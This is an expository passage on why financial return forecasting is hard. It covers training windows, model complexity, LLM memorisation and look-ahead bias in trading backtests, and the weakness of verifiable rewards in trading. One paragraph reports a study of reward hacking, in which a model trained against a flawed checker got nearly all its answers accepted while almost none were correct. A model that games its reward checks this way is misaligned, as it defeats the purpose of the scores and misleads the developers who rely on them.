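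t = m / (σ/√Y) = Sharpe ratio × √Y.

Researchers often require a t-statistic of about 2, which a strategy with no edge would exceed by luck about 2% of the time. Reaching 2 takes 16 years at a Sharpe ratio of 0.5 and four years at a Sharpe ratio of 1. A two-week trial would need a Sharpe ratio of about 10. Over these periods, a strategy with a real edge has only an even chance of passing the test, and it needs about twice as long for an 80% chance.

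The formula assumes a constant edge. Suppose the Sharpe ratio starts at 1 and halves every 58 months, the rate in Meng and Chen's model when there are no AI traders. The expected t-statistic after Y years is then

(1 − e^(−λY)) / (λ√Y), with λ = 0.144.

The strategy's t-statistic peaks at about 1.7 after nearly nine years and then falls. A trader who required a t-statistic of 2 would probably reject the strategy, even though its expected return was positive throughout.

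Noticing that an edge has gone is just as hard. If a strategy's Sharpe ratio drops from 1 to zero overnight, it takes about four years for the average return since the drop to fall two standard errors below the old average. A trader who abandons the strategy after a bad quarter is usually reacting to noise, but waiting for proof may mean trading for years without an edge.

Traders who can make many independent bets learn faster. A strategy with 100 times as many independent trades, all equally good after costs, has ten times the Sharpe ratio, so traders need a hundredth of the time to learn as much about it. This favours strategies that trade quickly or across many assets, provided the trades are independent.

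### Larger models need longer windows

An average is a single number, while a model with p parameters must estimate p numbers from the same returns. In an ordinary linear regression with many more observations than parameters, the noise term grows to about s²p/n, and the best window becomes

n = (2s²p/d²)^(1/3).

With the original values of s and d, a model with 10 parameters needs 271 days of data and has a typical error of 0.24% a day. A model with 100 parameters needs 585 days and has an error of 0.51%.

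The larger model may still forecast better, because it can capture patterns that an average misses. Going from one parameter to ten raises the squared error by 0.043, so the extra parameters improve the forecast only if they explain more than about 4% of the variance of daily returns, which is a lot. If the drift were a tenth as fast, the threshold would be about 0.9%. The best model size therefore depends on how fast the market is changing, which the trader doesn't know.

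### Choosing the model and the window together

Capponi, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Nonstationarity-Complexity Tradeoff in Return Prediction*, proved a more general version of this trade-off and designed a method for dealing with it. They first compared three ways to forecast the returns of 17 US industries: a linear model trained on the last 64 months, a random forest (an average of many decision trees) trained on the same months, and a random forest trained on all the history. During each of the three US recessions between 1990 and 2009, the linear model beat the random forest trained on all the history in more than half of the industries.

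Their theory concerns a model's excess error, the amount by which its average squared error exceeds that of the best possible forecast. For a model trained on the last k months, they proved that the excess error is, with high probability, at most a constant times the sum of three terms:

- *Misspecification* is the excess error of the best model of the chosen type. A linear model can't reproduce a curved relation, however much data it has.
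- *Statistical uncertainty* depends on the number of training observations and on how easily models of this type fit random noise. For a linear model with p predictors and B observations, it is proportional to p/B, as in the formula above.
- *Non-stationarity* is the largest total variation distance between the current distribution and that of any month in the window. This distance is the biggest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. If a large fall has a 3% chance under one and a 10% chance under the other, the distance is at least 0.07.

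A more flexible model reduces misspecification but raises statistical uncertainty. Training on a longer window lowers that uncertainty, but the window may include months when the market behaved differently. A refined version of the bound separates concept drift from covariate shift. Covariate shift alone can hurt a flexible model with many predictors.

In one of the paper's examples, the true relation is a straight line plus a fixed wave of height γ, and the slope of the line changes by η each period. A linear model misses the wave, while a flexible model can fit it but needs more data. Ignoring constants, the results are:

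| Model | Best window | Error bound |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | η^(−1/2) | γ² + η^(1/2) |
| Flexible | η^(−3/5) | η^(2/5) |

If η is 0.0001, the linear model has a window of 100 periods and a bound of γ² + 0.01, and the flexible model has a window of 251 periods and a bound of 0.025. The linear model therefore has the lower bound if γ is less than about 0.12. As η shrinks, the flexible model has the lower bound for smaller and smaller waves.

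Capponi and colleagues also proved that no method can avoid the non-stationarity term in the worst case. Slow, smooth drift is milder than the worst case. The bound grows in proportion to the size of the change, but in the simple formula above, a small drift in the average adds only the square of the lag.

Their method, Adaptive Tournament Model Selection (ATOMS), chooses the type of model and the training window together. Each month it works as follows:

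1. It randomly assigns 80% of the trading days in every past month to training and 20% to validation.
2. It trains a set of candidates, which combine linear models and random forests, various settings, and training windows of 1, 4, 16, 64 or more months.
3. To compare two candidates, it calculates the difference between their squared errors on the validation days, and chooses how many months of validation data to count.
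4. It picks one candidate at random and compares it with all the others. Those that beat it go through to the next round, and the process repeats until the chosen candidate beats everyone left.
5. It uses the winner to forecast the following month.

Step 3 is the main idea. For every possible validation window, ATOMS estimates a margin of error from noise. It then compares the window's result with those of shorter windows and treats any difference beyond what noise can explain as a sign of stale data. It chooses the window with the smallest sum of the margin of error and this excess difference.

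Suppose ATOMS has only two windows to choose from. Over the last six months, model A beats model B by 0.4, with a margin of error of 0.3. Over the last 60 months, B beats A by 0.3, with a margin of 0.1. The results differ by 0.7, and noise can explain 0.4 of that, so the remaining 0.3 is counted as error from stale data in the longer window. Adding the 0.1 margin brings the longer window's total error to 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the shorter window, so ATOMS uses the shorter window and picks A.

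ATOMS guarantees that, with high probability, the selected model's error is within a constant and logarithmic factors of the smallest three-part bound for any available combination of model type and training window. It doesn't need the dates of market changes as an input. The proof assumes bounded returns and independence between months, and the bound for even the shortest window includes the distance between last month's distribution and this month's. If the market changes abruptly tomorrow, the guarantee offers little protection until new data arrive.

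### What adaptive selection gained

Capponi and colleagues tested ATOMS on returns from January 1990 to November 2016, with training data starting in September 1987. The 129 predictors were 15 factors from an earlier deep-learning study, three standard factors (the market, company size and value), 94 portfolios sorted by company characteristics, and the past returns of the 17 industries.

They scored the forecasts by out-of-sample R², which here is one minus the ratio of the sum of squared forecast errors to the sum of squared returns. A forecast of zero scores 0, and worse forecasts score below 0. The first four methods in the table choose from the same candidates and differ only in how much validation history they use.

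| Method | 1990–2016 | 1990 recession | 2001 recession | 2007–09 recession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMS | 0.049 | 0.027 | 0.125 | 0.041 |
| Last 32 months | 0.022 | 0.009 | 0.096 | −0.001 |
| Last 128 months | 0.041 | −0.031 | 0.123 | 0.035 |
| All history | 0.043 | −0.031 | 0.117 | 0.039 |
| Cross-validation, last 36 months | 0.035 | −0.009 | 0.071 | 0.014 |
| Regime-switching model | −0.026 | −0.441 | 0.081 | −0.008 |

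The 14% improvement the paper reports is the rise from 0.043 to 0.049, or an additional 0.6% of the variation in returns. ATOMS also scored highest in all three recessions, although its lead over the best fixed window was tiny in 2001 and 2007–09. The regime-switching model did badly, perhaps because in 1990 it had to estimate two sets of 129 coefficients from less than three years of data.

Training only on recent data did not always work best in a crisis. Among the fixed windows, the shortest did best in 1990, the 128-month window in 2001 and the full history in 2007–09. A long window can help when it includes an earlier, similar crisis.

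The 1990 result should be treated with caution because it covers only five months and 17 industries that tend to move together. The 32-month window and the full history also overlapped almost completely at that point. From July 1990, only the full history still included the October 1987 crash, so the gap between them may be due more to that one extreme month than to any general advantage of recent data.

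Another weakness is that step 1 picks validation days at random, which inflated scores in Everesteer's tests. This can't inflate the scores in the table, because they come from later months, but it could lead ATOMS to choose an overfitted model.

It is also unclear whether a trader could have profited from the forecasts. Capponi and colleagues used them to bet on some industries and against others every day, and report an average monthly Sharpe ratio of 0.33 for ATOMS and 0.30 for the full history. These figures are after trading costs, but the assumed costs are close to zero because they divide a yearly cost of 0.04% by 252 and charge the result, about 0.00016%, on the amount traded each day. The ATOMS portfolio traded about 12 times its own value each month. If each trade cost 0.04% of its value, trading costs would be about 0.5% of the portfolio's value a month.

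Costs like these are one reason Küçükoğlu (2026), in *Can AI Agents Beat the Random Walk?*, distinguishes patterns a model can detect from patterns investors can profit from. The study provides good evidence that choosing the window adaptively improves forecasts, but much weaker evidence that doing so makes money.

### The dispute over very large models

So far, the argument has favoured small models when the market changes quickly. *The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) argues instead that simple models badly understate how predictable returns are, and that models with more parameters than observations do better. *The Virtue of Complexity* (Kelly, 2025) advises using as many parameters as the analyst can compute. Kelly is head of machine learning at AQR, a fund manager that sells machine-learning strategies.

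In their best-known test, the researchers forecast the monthly return of the US stock market from 1926 to 2020. They started with 15 ordinary predictors, such as interest rates, inflation and the previous month's return. They combined these with random weights and passed each combination through a wave-shaped function, which produced up to 12,000 new predictors called random features. They trained a linear model on these features, using only the 12 months of data before each forecast.

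Such a model fits its 12 training months perfectly, which would normally suggest severe overfitting. Forecasts are most erratic when the number of features is close to the number of observations. When there are more features than observations, many sets of coefficients fit the data perfectly, and the method picks the set with the smallest sum of squares.

Suppose the only training month has a return of 2% and every feature equals 1. With one feature, the coefficient must be 2. With 100 features, the smallest coefficients that fit are 0.02 each. If the features are randomly +1 or −1 in the next month, the one-feature model forecasts a gain or loss of 2%. The 100-feature model's typical forecast is about a tenth the size, 0.2%, because most of its terms cancel.

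Kelly reports that the market-timing strategy had an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.4, with a t-statistic of 2.9 for its return above buy-and-hold. Performance also rose with model complexity in other countries' shares, in bonds and in futures. Kelly argues that a small model is better only if it has exactly the right form, which no model of the market has. He adds that this doesn't justify including arbitrary predictors.

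At least six papers had challenged the claim by August 2025, according to the Bloomberg article *AQR's Hard to Believe Study Spurs Clash* (Lee, 2025). *Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) gives perhaps the most damaging explanation, that the model learned almost nothing from its 12 months of data.

When a model of this kind has more features than observations, its forecast is a weighted sum of the returns in its training window. The weights depend mainly on how closely the predictors in each past month resemble the current ones. With thousands of random features, the similarity between two months is approximately

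exp(−2 × squared distance between their predictors).

A distance of 0.5 gives a similarity of 0.61, and a distance of 1 gives 0.14. Interest rates and dividend yields change slowly, so the most similar month is usually the latest one. The model therefore puts the most weight on recent returns and buys after the market has risen, which is momentum, a strategy traders have used for decades. When the predictors are volatile, all past months look less similar and the model takes smaller positions.

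Nagel tested this explanation in several ways:

- He built a simple momentum strategy with declining weights on the last 12 returns and smaller positions when the predictors were volatile. Its information ratio, a Sharpe ratio for returns that the market doesn't explain, was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the model with 12,000 features. Allowing for the simple strategy removed about two thirds of the large model's alpha.
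- He altered the returns so that gains tended to precede losses. The large model still bet on momentum and lost money.
- He randomly flipped the signs of changes in the predictors, which destroyed much of their information but kept their persistence and volatility. The information ratio barely fell, from 0.26 to 0.23.

He also calculated how much a model could learn from 12 monthly observations under ideal conditions. Even with exactly the right 12,000 predictors, its expected yearly Sharpe ratio would be about 0.02, or 0.10 if returns contained no noise. From twelve months of data, a model can learn about at most 12 directions in a 12,000-dimensional space.

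In Nagel's version, the large model's information ratio of 0.255 reached a t-statistic of 2.4 only because the test covered about 90 years of data. Almost all the gains came before the 1970s, so a trader who waited for statistical significance would have missed them.

Other critics found different problems. Buncic showed that simple models could achieve higher Sharpe ratios after two design changes, including averaging the forecasts from different random draws before measuring performance. Cartea, Jin and Shi showed that errors in the predictors can reverse the benefit of complexity. Elmore and Strauss (2025) found that, with a strong penalty on large coefficients, the forecasts had a 97.5% correlation with the average return over the past 12 months.

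Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, replied that the criticisms have little bearing on their theory or results. 양 (2025), in *Virtue of Complexity*, summarised their answers in a seminar at Seoul National University. They replied to Buncic that an average of many simple models is itself a complex model, and to Cartea and colleagues that enough added noise will ruin any model.

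They answered Nagel with a placebo test. When they replaced the predictors with artificial ones that were just as persistent but unrelated to returns, the forecasting power disappeared. They also argued that a simple strategy that imitates a complex model is only a compressed version of it.

Nagel's response to the placebo test is convincing. The artificial predictors had constant volatility, which removed the feature that determined when the model took smaller positions. His own test kept the changing volatility, and the model still performed well. The compression argument is also weak, because the large model kept betting on momentum in data where momentum lost money, and a model that had learned the pattern from its data should have stopped.

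### Scaling when data about the present are scarce

Nagel accepts that a large model with suitable limits on its coefficients will often beat a small one that omits relevant predictors. He also points to a related study in which a model forecasting individual shares did better with 360 months of data than with 12, as one would expect if it was really learning. Thousands of shares provide more information each month than a single index, but not thousands of times more, because they tend to move together.

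The two sides therefore disagree less about how large a model should be than about how much it can learn from a short history. Using a long history brings back the problem of drift, which the original theory leaves out. Capponi and colleagues quote Kelly and Malamud as acknowledging that models still need to become robust to structural breaks. In the wave example, a more complex model does better than a simpler one when drift is slow but worse when drift is fast.

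Kelly has defended large financial models by pointing to the success of large language models. The comparison is incomplete because developers trained those models on ever more text. Monthly US market returns from 1926 to 2020 amount to about 1,140 observations, and each new month adds one. A bigger model may make better use of them and can also draw on news and company reports, but it can't produce more observations of the current regime.

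The window formula depends on how much a model must learn from recent returns, so a frontier model doesn't need market data in proportion to its billions of weights. Kelly and Malamud similarly distinguish a model's nominal complexity from its effective complexity. A model that learned in pretraining how higher interest rates affect banks may need only a few recent observations to adjust its forecasts. If what it learned no longer holds, it also needs recent data to correct the mistake, and recent data are scarce.

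## What pretraining on the past teaches, and why backtests mislead

A frontier model takes a great deal of financial knowledge from its training text, and some of it stays useful much longer than the rest:

- *General knowledge* lasts. Bond prices fall when interest rates rise because of how bonds work, and that will still be true in ten years.
- *Relations that held in the period covered* may not last. Text from 2000 to 2021 often describes bonds as protection against a fall in shares, and that protection failed in 2022.
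- *Memory of particular outcomes* is useless for future trades. Nvidia's shares roughly tripled in the first nine months of 2023. A model that knows this will look brilliant in a backtest of 2023, but it can't make the same trade again.

Pretraining does not distinguish between memorizing share prices and learning what moves them, because both lower a model's training loss.

### The knowledge cutoff and what search repairs

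A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training text ends. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models on a period that ended in November 2026. By then, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, with a cutoff of January 2025, was 22 months out of date, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5 was five months behind.

Developers can supply facts a model is missing by letting it search the web or by putting recent prices and news in its input. Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025), in *The Memorization Problem*, asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for the daily closing level of the S&P 500. Its average error was 0.6% for dates before its training cutoff of October 2023 and 16.9% for dates after it. When they supplied the two previous closing levels, the error after the cutoff fell to 0.6%. But the recent levels did little to help the model predict the direction of the day's move, which it got right only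 54% of the time. Over 319 days, that is hard to distinguish from guessing.

The model still interprets today's news using relations it learned from older text, and the news may already be in the price. Wang ran two models on 56 large US shares with and without headlines, in 18 matched pairs. Removing the headlines changed the total return by −0.3 percentage points (95% interval −3.4 to +2.7). These agents decided once a week and traded the next morning, so the result is little evidence of how headlines would affect a system that trades within seconds.

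Search can also leak future information into a backtest by returning pages from after the simulated date, and even a few hours matter. Wang tested a simple rule that buys after good company news and sells short after bad news. Many backtests match headlines to prices by calendar date, so a headline from 4:05 p.m. counts as known at the 4:00 p.m. close. Tested that way, the rule earned 0.32% per trade. When Wang used each headline's actual publication time and traded at the next opening price, the rule lost 0.07% per trade.

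### How a model "predicts" the past

A researcher can remove every late headline and still have look-ahead bias, because the model itself has read what happened next. Suppose the researcher asks GPT-4o whether to buy Nvidia on 3 January 2023:

1. The researcher supplies only prices and news from before that day, so the input is clean.
2. The model's weights come from text up to October 2023, which includes many articles explaining Nvidia's rise.
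3. The company's name and the date make those articles relevant. The model need not recall a price. It may simply treat a line about demand for AI chips as more important than a reader in January 2023 would have.
4. The simulated account buys, the shares triple, and the backtest records the gain as forecasting skill.

The researcher wants the answer of a model trained only on text up to January 2023, but observes the answer of a model trained on everything up to October. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that nobody can work out the first from the second without further assumptions. A small calculation shows why. If a model remembers the direction of the market on a fraction r of days, and is right with probability p on the others, its accuracy is

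r + (1 − r) × p.

The closing levels GPT-4o recalled gave the right direction for the S&P 500 on about 81% of days before its training cutoff. A model with no skill (p = 0.5) would match this score if it remembered 61% of days, and a skilled model (p = 0.7) would match it if it remembered 35%. Either would earn roughly 0.5% a day in a backtest, assuming daily volatility is 1% and its mistakes are no more common on days with large moves. After the cutoff, the unskilled model would earn nothing on average.

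Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date does not work. Lopez-Lira and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to ignore everything after 2010 and asked whether US economic growth in a given quarter exceeded 2.5%. It answered correctly for 97.6% of quarters before 2010 and 98.0% of those after. For quarters after its actual training cutoff, it was right 40% of the time, although that figure covers only about half a dozen quarters.

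A model that fails a recall test may still have memorized the data. With no other information, GPT-4o correctly identified the direction of Apple's monthly price moves 73% of the time for months before its training cutoff. When it was also given the two previous month-end prices, it was right 84% of the time. A recall test therefore sets a minimum on what the model has stored, and a trading prompt that contains many prices and news items may bring out more.

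### Published trading agents under harder tests

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested how trading agents perform in a period their model could not have memorized. It ran five published systems on GPT-4o, trading NASDAQ-100 shares in the middle half of 2021, before the model's training cutoff, and in the second half of 2024, after it. The market returned 13.8% in the first period and 13.4% in the second, but the agents' total returns fell by 50% to 72% and their Sharpe ratios by 51% to 62%.

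The paper overstates the drop by calling it a collapse to "a statistical zero", since 28% to 50% of the return remained. Two periods with similar market returns can also differ in volatility or in which shares did well. Memory would produce such a drop, but concept drift or luck could too.

Three further experiments point more directly at memory:

- On 2,000 questions about prices and market events from January 2022 to June 2023, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Grok 3 averaged between 85% and 93%, depending on the type of question.
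- Changing the inputs, for example by removing an earnings report or replacing the price history with a random walk, left between 69% and 82% of the agents' predictions the same. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that nearly always says "buy" would also score high without remembering anything.
- Fine-tuning two small models on market data from 2020 to 2022 raised their accuracy on part of that same period from 52% to 72% and from 55% to 77%. Their accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth.

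Apart from memory, choosing only a few months and a few famous shares for a backtest can make a strategy look better than it is. The original test of FinMem, one of these agents, covered five shares over six months, and that of TradingAgents covered three shares over three months. In *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2025) built a framework called FINSABER to test whether such results hold up. They first repeated FinMem's best-known trade, on Tesla. The original report gave a 62% gain, but over the same six months they got 5% with GPT-4o and 20% with the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

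They then tested FinMem and a second agent, FinAgent, on data from 2004 to 2024. They picked shares from the S&P 500 as it stood at the start of each test window, including companies that later left the stock market. For randomly chosen shares, the results were:

| Strategy | Yearly return | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Buy and hold | 6.7% | 0.32 |
| FinAgent | 4.5% | 0.09 |
| FinMem | −0.1% | −0.25 |

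Among shares with strong recent gains, FinAgent earned more than buying and holding, 14.0% a year against 9.9%, but with a much lower Sharpe ratio. Neither agent had statistically significant alpha. The study also concludes that the agents are too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. The conclusion about falling markets has little evidence behind it, because the S&P 500 fell by the required 20% in only one calendar year of the sample, 2008.

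GPT-4o's training data covered most of these 20 years, yet the agents still did worse than buying and holding. Li, Kim and colleagues point out that any leakage should have helped them, so memory does not guarantee a good backtest. Wang found the same with a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. With no data supplied, it ranked the 2022 moves of individual shares well, with a correlation of 0.69 between its guesses and the actual moves, against 0.25 for moves after its cutoff. Yet giving it the real names did not improve its forecasts. Across 43 matched pairs of runs, showing names and dates raised returns by 1.3 percentage points on average, but those agents were simply holding more of the market. How much memory inflates a result seems to depend on the task, the shares and the prompt.

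### Three ways to keep the future out

Masking, which replaces names, dates and other identifying details, works poorly on text. Lopez-Lira and colleagues removed company names, numbers, places and dates from the opening statements of earnings calls, in which executives discuss results with investors. GPT-4o still identified the company in every Apple, Meta and Microsoft call. It also recognised a call by Ethan Allen, a furniture maker, from remarks about production delays and a large order. Removing dates from newspaper headlines fails as well. When given a day's front-page headlines from before its cutoff, the model identified the right month and year 90% of the time.

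Masking a company's name can also remove general knowledge that an honest forecaster would use, such as what the company sells, who its rivals are and how it might react to higher interest rates.

A second remedy is to train a model only on text from before the test date. *Large Language Models* (2024), an econometric framework, shows that a prediction test is valid if the researcher has a suitable guarantee about the training data. Date-limited models provide one by design. *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (2025) presents two such models, ChronoBERT and ChronoGPT, and reports that look-ahead bias in forecasting share returns from news is "relatively modest".

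*DatedGPT* (2026) supports this with 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024. When a model's score for the news was one standard deviation higher, the next day's return was higher by 0.30 percentage points for PIT-4B, a date-limited model, compared with 0.35 for Llama-2-7B and 0.27 for Gemma-3-4B, two ordinary models. If memory had driven these forecasts, both ordinary models should have been clearly ahead. The models differ in other ways, so the comparison is rough, but it is good evidence that not every forecast from news is recall. Memory is less useful for judging the tone of one headline than for naming the level of the S&P 500.

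Date-limited models are expensive because a 20-year backtest needs a series of them, and old text is scarce. The ones in these studies are also far smaller than frontier models. A good result from these smaller models shows that the method can work without memory, but investors can't use it to judge how much of a frontier model's backtest to believe.

The cleanest remedy is to test models only on data from after their training cutoff, as *StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) does. Live contests go further, since nobody knows the outcome when the model decides. But these tests produce short samples, usually from one market. Confirming a strategy with a Sharpe ratio of 1 takes about four years, and by then developers will have replaced the model several times. Some researchers check a long pre-cutoff backtest against a few months of later data, but Lopez-Lira and colleagues show that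 this check has too little statistical power to tell skill from undetected memorization.

### The Tsinghua test

Masking should work better on prices than on text, because numbers contain fewer clues. *From Knowing to Doing* (Zhu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a study from Tsinghua University and the AI company StepFun, applied masking to the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. Ten frontier models each managed a simulated 1 million yuan from January 2024 to 10 April 2026, or 548 trading days. They could look up prices, trading volumes and indicators derived from them, but not news. The system replaced every company name with an alias such as "asset_0042" and every date with a day number.

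The researchers also split each portfolio's return into three parts: the return common to all the shares, the return from favoring styles such as recent winners or volatile shares, and the remainder, called stock selection. Stock selection shows whether the model picked better shares than others of the same style. Turnover is the amount traded in a year, as a multiple of the portfolio.

| Model | Total return | Stock selection | Turnover |
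|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | −0.7% | 32 |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | −14.9% | 14 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | +61.0% | −4.7% | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +0.2% | 32 |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | +56.3% | −7.4% | 44 |
| *CSI 300 index* | +36.9% | | |
| Step-3.5-Flash | +21.9% | −13.7% | 25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | −38.5% | 101 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +1.4% | −43.0% | 73 |
| GLM-5.1 | −3.6% | −61.9% | 100 |
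| Kimi-K2.6 | −24.2% | −77.8% | 85 |

Five models beat the index, but none did so by picking better shares within a style. Qwen's lead came largely from the styles it held, which added 29 percentage points. Choosing styles that are about to do well is also a skill, but we can't tell from a single period whether Qwen chose well or happened to hold what was rising. The four worst models traded the most. At the study's average fee of 0.1% of the amount traded, GLM-5.1 paid about 10% of its portfolio a year.

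To test whether the masking removed all leakage, Zhu and colleagues showed the same ten models masked data for 200 share-date combinations and asked them to identify the company and the date. No model's first guess at the company was right more than 3% of the time, and none got both the company (in five guesses) and the date (within seven trading days) right more than 1.5% of the time. The researchers call the remaining leakage negligible.

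The results on dates are less reassuring. GLM-5.1 placed 16% of the samples within seven trading days of the true date and Gemini 3.1 Pro placed 15%, compared with 2% for random guessing. A model that recognises the autumn of 2024, when Chinese shares rose by about a quarter in two months, can profit without identifying any company. A trading agent also sees far more data over two years than one sample contains, which could make dates easier to recognise. Still, the three models that were best at guessing dates all finished well below the index, so this ability did not obviously help them.

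Comparing masked and unmasked runs suggests that names and dates had a small effect. Over ten periods of about two months each, median returns were 1.0 to 1.3 percentage points lower with masking for GPT-5.5, Doubao and Claude, and 0.3 points higher for Step-3.5-Flash. The lower returns may reflect the models being unable to use either their memories or their general knowledge about the companies.

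A single test period is weak evidence of skill, even when it lasts more than two years. Qwen's annual information ratio against the index was 0.48. Multiplying that by the square root of 2.2, the length of the test in years, gives a t-statistic of about 0.7, far below the usual threshold of 2, and Qwen was the best of ten. Kimi's shortfall has a t-statistic of only −1.1. Repeated runs of one model may also differ widely. GPT-5.5's median return was 61%, but the average used for its three-part split was 37%. In a six-week live test reported in HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World*, Kimi was among the best models and Claude among the heavier losers, the opposite of their order in the Tsinghua test. Qwen came first in both tests and DeepSeek did badly in both, though the model versions and conditions differed.

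In *AI cannot pick stocks*, Klement (2026) draws a firmer conclusion from the Tsinghua results than one market and one period can support. Wang's study makes that conclusion more plausible because it covers a rising market, a falling one and a crash, and none of its 91 runs had significant alpha. The average alpha was −2.3% a year. The study also shows that a single run is weak evidence, since two runs of the same model differing only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, compared with 8.7 points between the best and worst models of 2026.

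### Memory or a changed market

Memorisation and non-stationarity both make live results worse than backtests. Memorisation inflates the backtest itself, so the strategy may never have had an edge, while non-stationarity shrinks an edge that was real. The gap between backtest and live returns looks the same in both cases, so it does not prove that the market changed.

The Tsinghua study contains some evidence against rapid change. Zhu and colleagues tested 18 conventional forecasting models, which learned from prices up to 2022 and had no text to memorise. Fourteen of them beat the index between 2024 and 2026 without retraining. The models used the same nine inputs in the same market, so their results are far from independent, but at least some of the relations they had learned evidently persisted.

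Date-limited models can be used to separate the effect of memory from the effect of a changing market. Suppose an ordinary model earns 20% in a test on 2021, before its cutoff, and 8% in a test on 2024, after it. Two date-limited models of equal ability, each with training text that ends just before its test, earn 11% and 8%. Neither could remember its test period, so the 3-point drop between them must come from the market or luck. The ordinary model's return dropped 12 points, so the estimated effect of memory is the remaining 9. In practice, it is hard to find models that differ only in memory.

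The timing of a decline also helps distinguish memory from a change in the market. A market change affects every model on the same date, while each model's memory ends at its own training cutoff. Claude Sonnet 4.6's cutoff is January 2026, a year later than Gemini 3.5 Flash's. If Claude led throughout 2025 and lost that lead soon after January 2026, memory would be the likelier cause. Memory could not explain a decline in both models at the same time in the summer of 2026.

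Retraining on newer text can teach a model about new market conditions, but it also makes the model harder to evaluate, because that text includes the outcomes of the months a researcher would have used to test it.

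## Why rewards that work for code, mathematics and law are weak in trading

Pretraining teaches a model what people have written about markets. Reinforcement learning could in principle teach it what makes money, but the profit on a single trade depends mostly on luck, and training reinforces whatever scored well, including lucky trades.

### One step of training

Much RLVR uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, divide one step into four parts:

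1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A computer scores each answer.
3. The training program subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This gives each answer's *advantage*.
4. The program adjusts the weights so that answers with positive advantages become more likely and answers with negative advantages become less likely.

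Suppose a model attempts a mathematics problem eight times. Two answers are right and score 1, and six are wrong and score 0. The average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.43 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight answers were wrong, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing. Rad and colleagues point out that the method therefore can't teach a model to solve a problem it never solves by chance.

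### What code, mathematics and law provide

Mathematics suits this method very well. The computer compares each answer with a known solution, so right answers nearly always score higher than wrong ones. The model can try the same problem thousands of times, testing a way of reasoning each time, and the correct answer does not change.

Code is similar, although its checks are less reliable because tests cover only some of the inputs a program may receive. Rad and colleagues measure a check's quality by J, the share of right answers it accepts minus the share of wrong answers it accepts. J is 1 for a perfect check and 0 for a coin flip. In their mathematical model, training improves the language model whenever J is positive, and a lower positive J only slows the improvement. When J is negative, training makes the model worse. They also trained a small model on Python tasks with deliberately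 corrupted scores, and its accuracy rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative, as predicted.

Researchers disagree about how much noise the method tolerates in practice. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) argues that it tolerates noise well. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that some of the evidence for tolerance came from supposedly noisy datasets that still contained correct answers.

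A checker's errors do the most harm when a model can learn to exploit them. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment in which training with a flawed checker raised the share of answers the checker accepted from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing what the score was meant to measure.

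Law has no equivalent of a program's tests. Developers can ask lawyers to write a rubric listing the points a good answer should make, and have a person or another model grade answers against it. Graders make mistakes, and a model may learn to get higher grades without giving better answers. Still, graders can assess an answer the same day, and the model can try again.

The law changes too. In June 2024, the US Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that had required courts to defer to federal agencies' reasonable readings of unclear statutes. A memo that correctly relied on *Chevron* before the ruling would be wrong after it. But the court published its decision, so a model with a search tool can find it and a developer can correct the rubric. No one announces a market change in this way, and traders may need years to infer it from their returns. Predicting who will win a lawsuit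 is more like trading, since the result comes late and depends partly on chance.

### How little one day's price move teaches

Suppose a share rises on 52% of days, and its rises and falls are equally large. "Buy" is then the best call every day. If a right call earns +1 and a wrong one −1, the average reward for "buy" is

0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04,

and the standard deviation is √(1 − 0.04²), or almost exactly 1. After n independent days, the average has a standard error of 1/√n. The reward is two standard errors above zero when

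0.04 = 2/√n, so n = 2,500.

That is about ten years of trading days. A trader with this edge would have a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 0.63 before costs, so the example isn't unusually harsh. It assumes the 52% stays constant for ten years, but the best training window in a changing market may be much shorter.

GRPO does not reduce this noise. Suppose the model writes eight answers for one day, four saying "buy" and four saying "sell". If the share rises, the "buy" answers score +1 and the "sell" answers −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so the advantages are also +1 and −1. If the share falls, the signs are reversed. Either way, GRPO reinforces the winning call as strongly as it would a correct proof. In about 24% of 252-day years, the share would fall on more days than it rose, and a model trained on such a year would learn to sell.

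The market rewards the right call on 52% of days and the wrong call on 48%, so J, the difference between the two rates, is 0.04. Because J is above zero, a model that makes the right call half the time would still learn, according to Rad and colleagues' equation, but 25 times more slowly than with a perfect check. This reassuring result applies poorly to markets because the equation assumes that each answer has its own independent chance of a wrong score. In trading, the same price move decides the scores of all the answers for a day, so only new days can average out the luck, and writing 800 answers for the same day instead of eight doesn't help.

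A model can learn faster if it applies one rule to many shares, but less than their number suggests, because shares tend to move together. If the outcomes for N shares have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent outcomes. With 500 shares and a correlation of 0.3, this comes to only 3.3 a day. Collecting 2,500 would take three years, compared with five days if the shares were independent.

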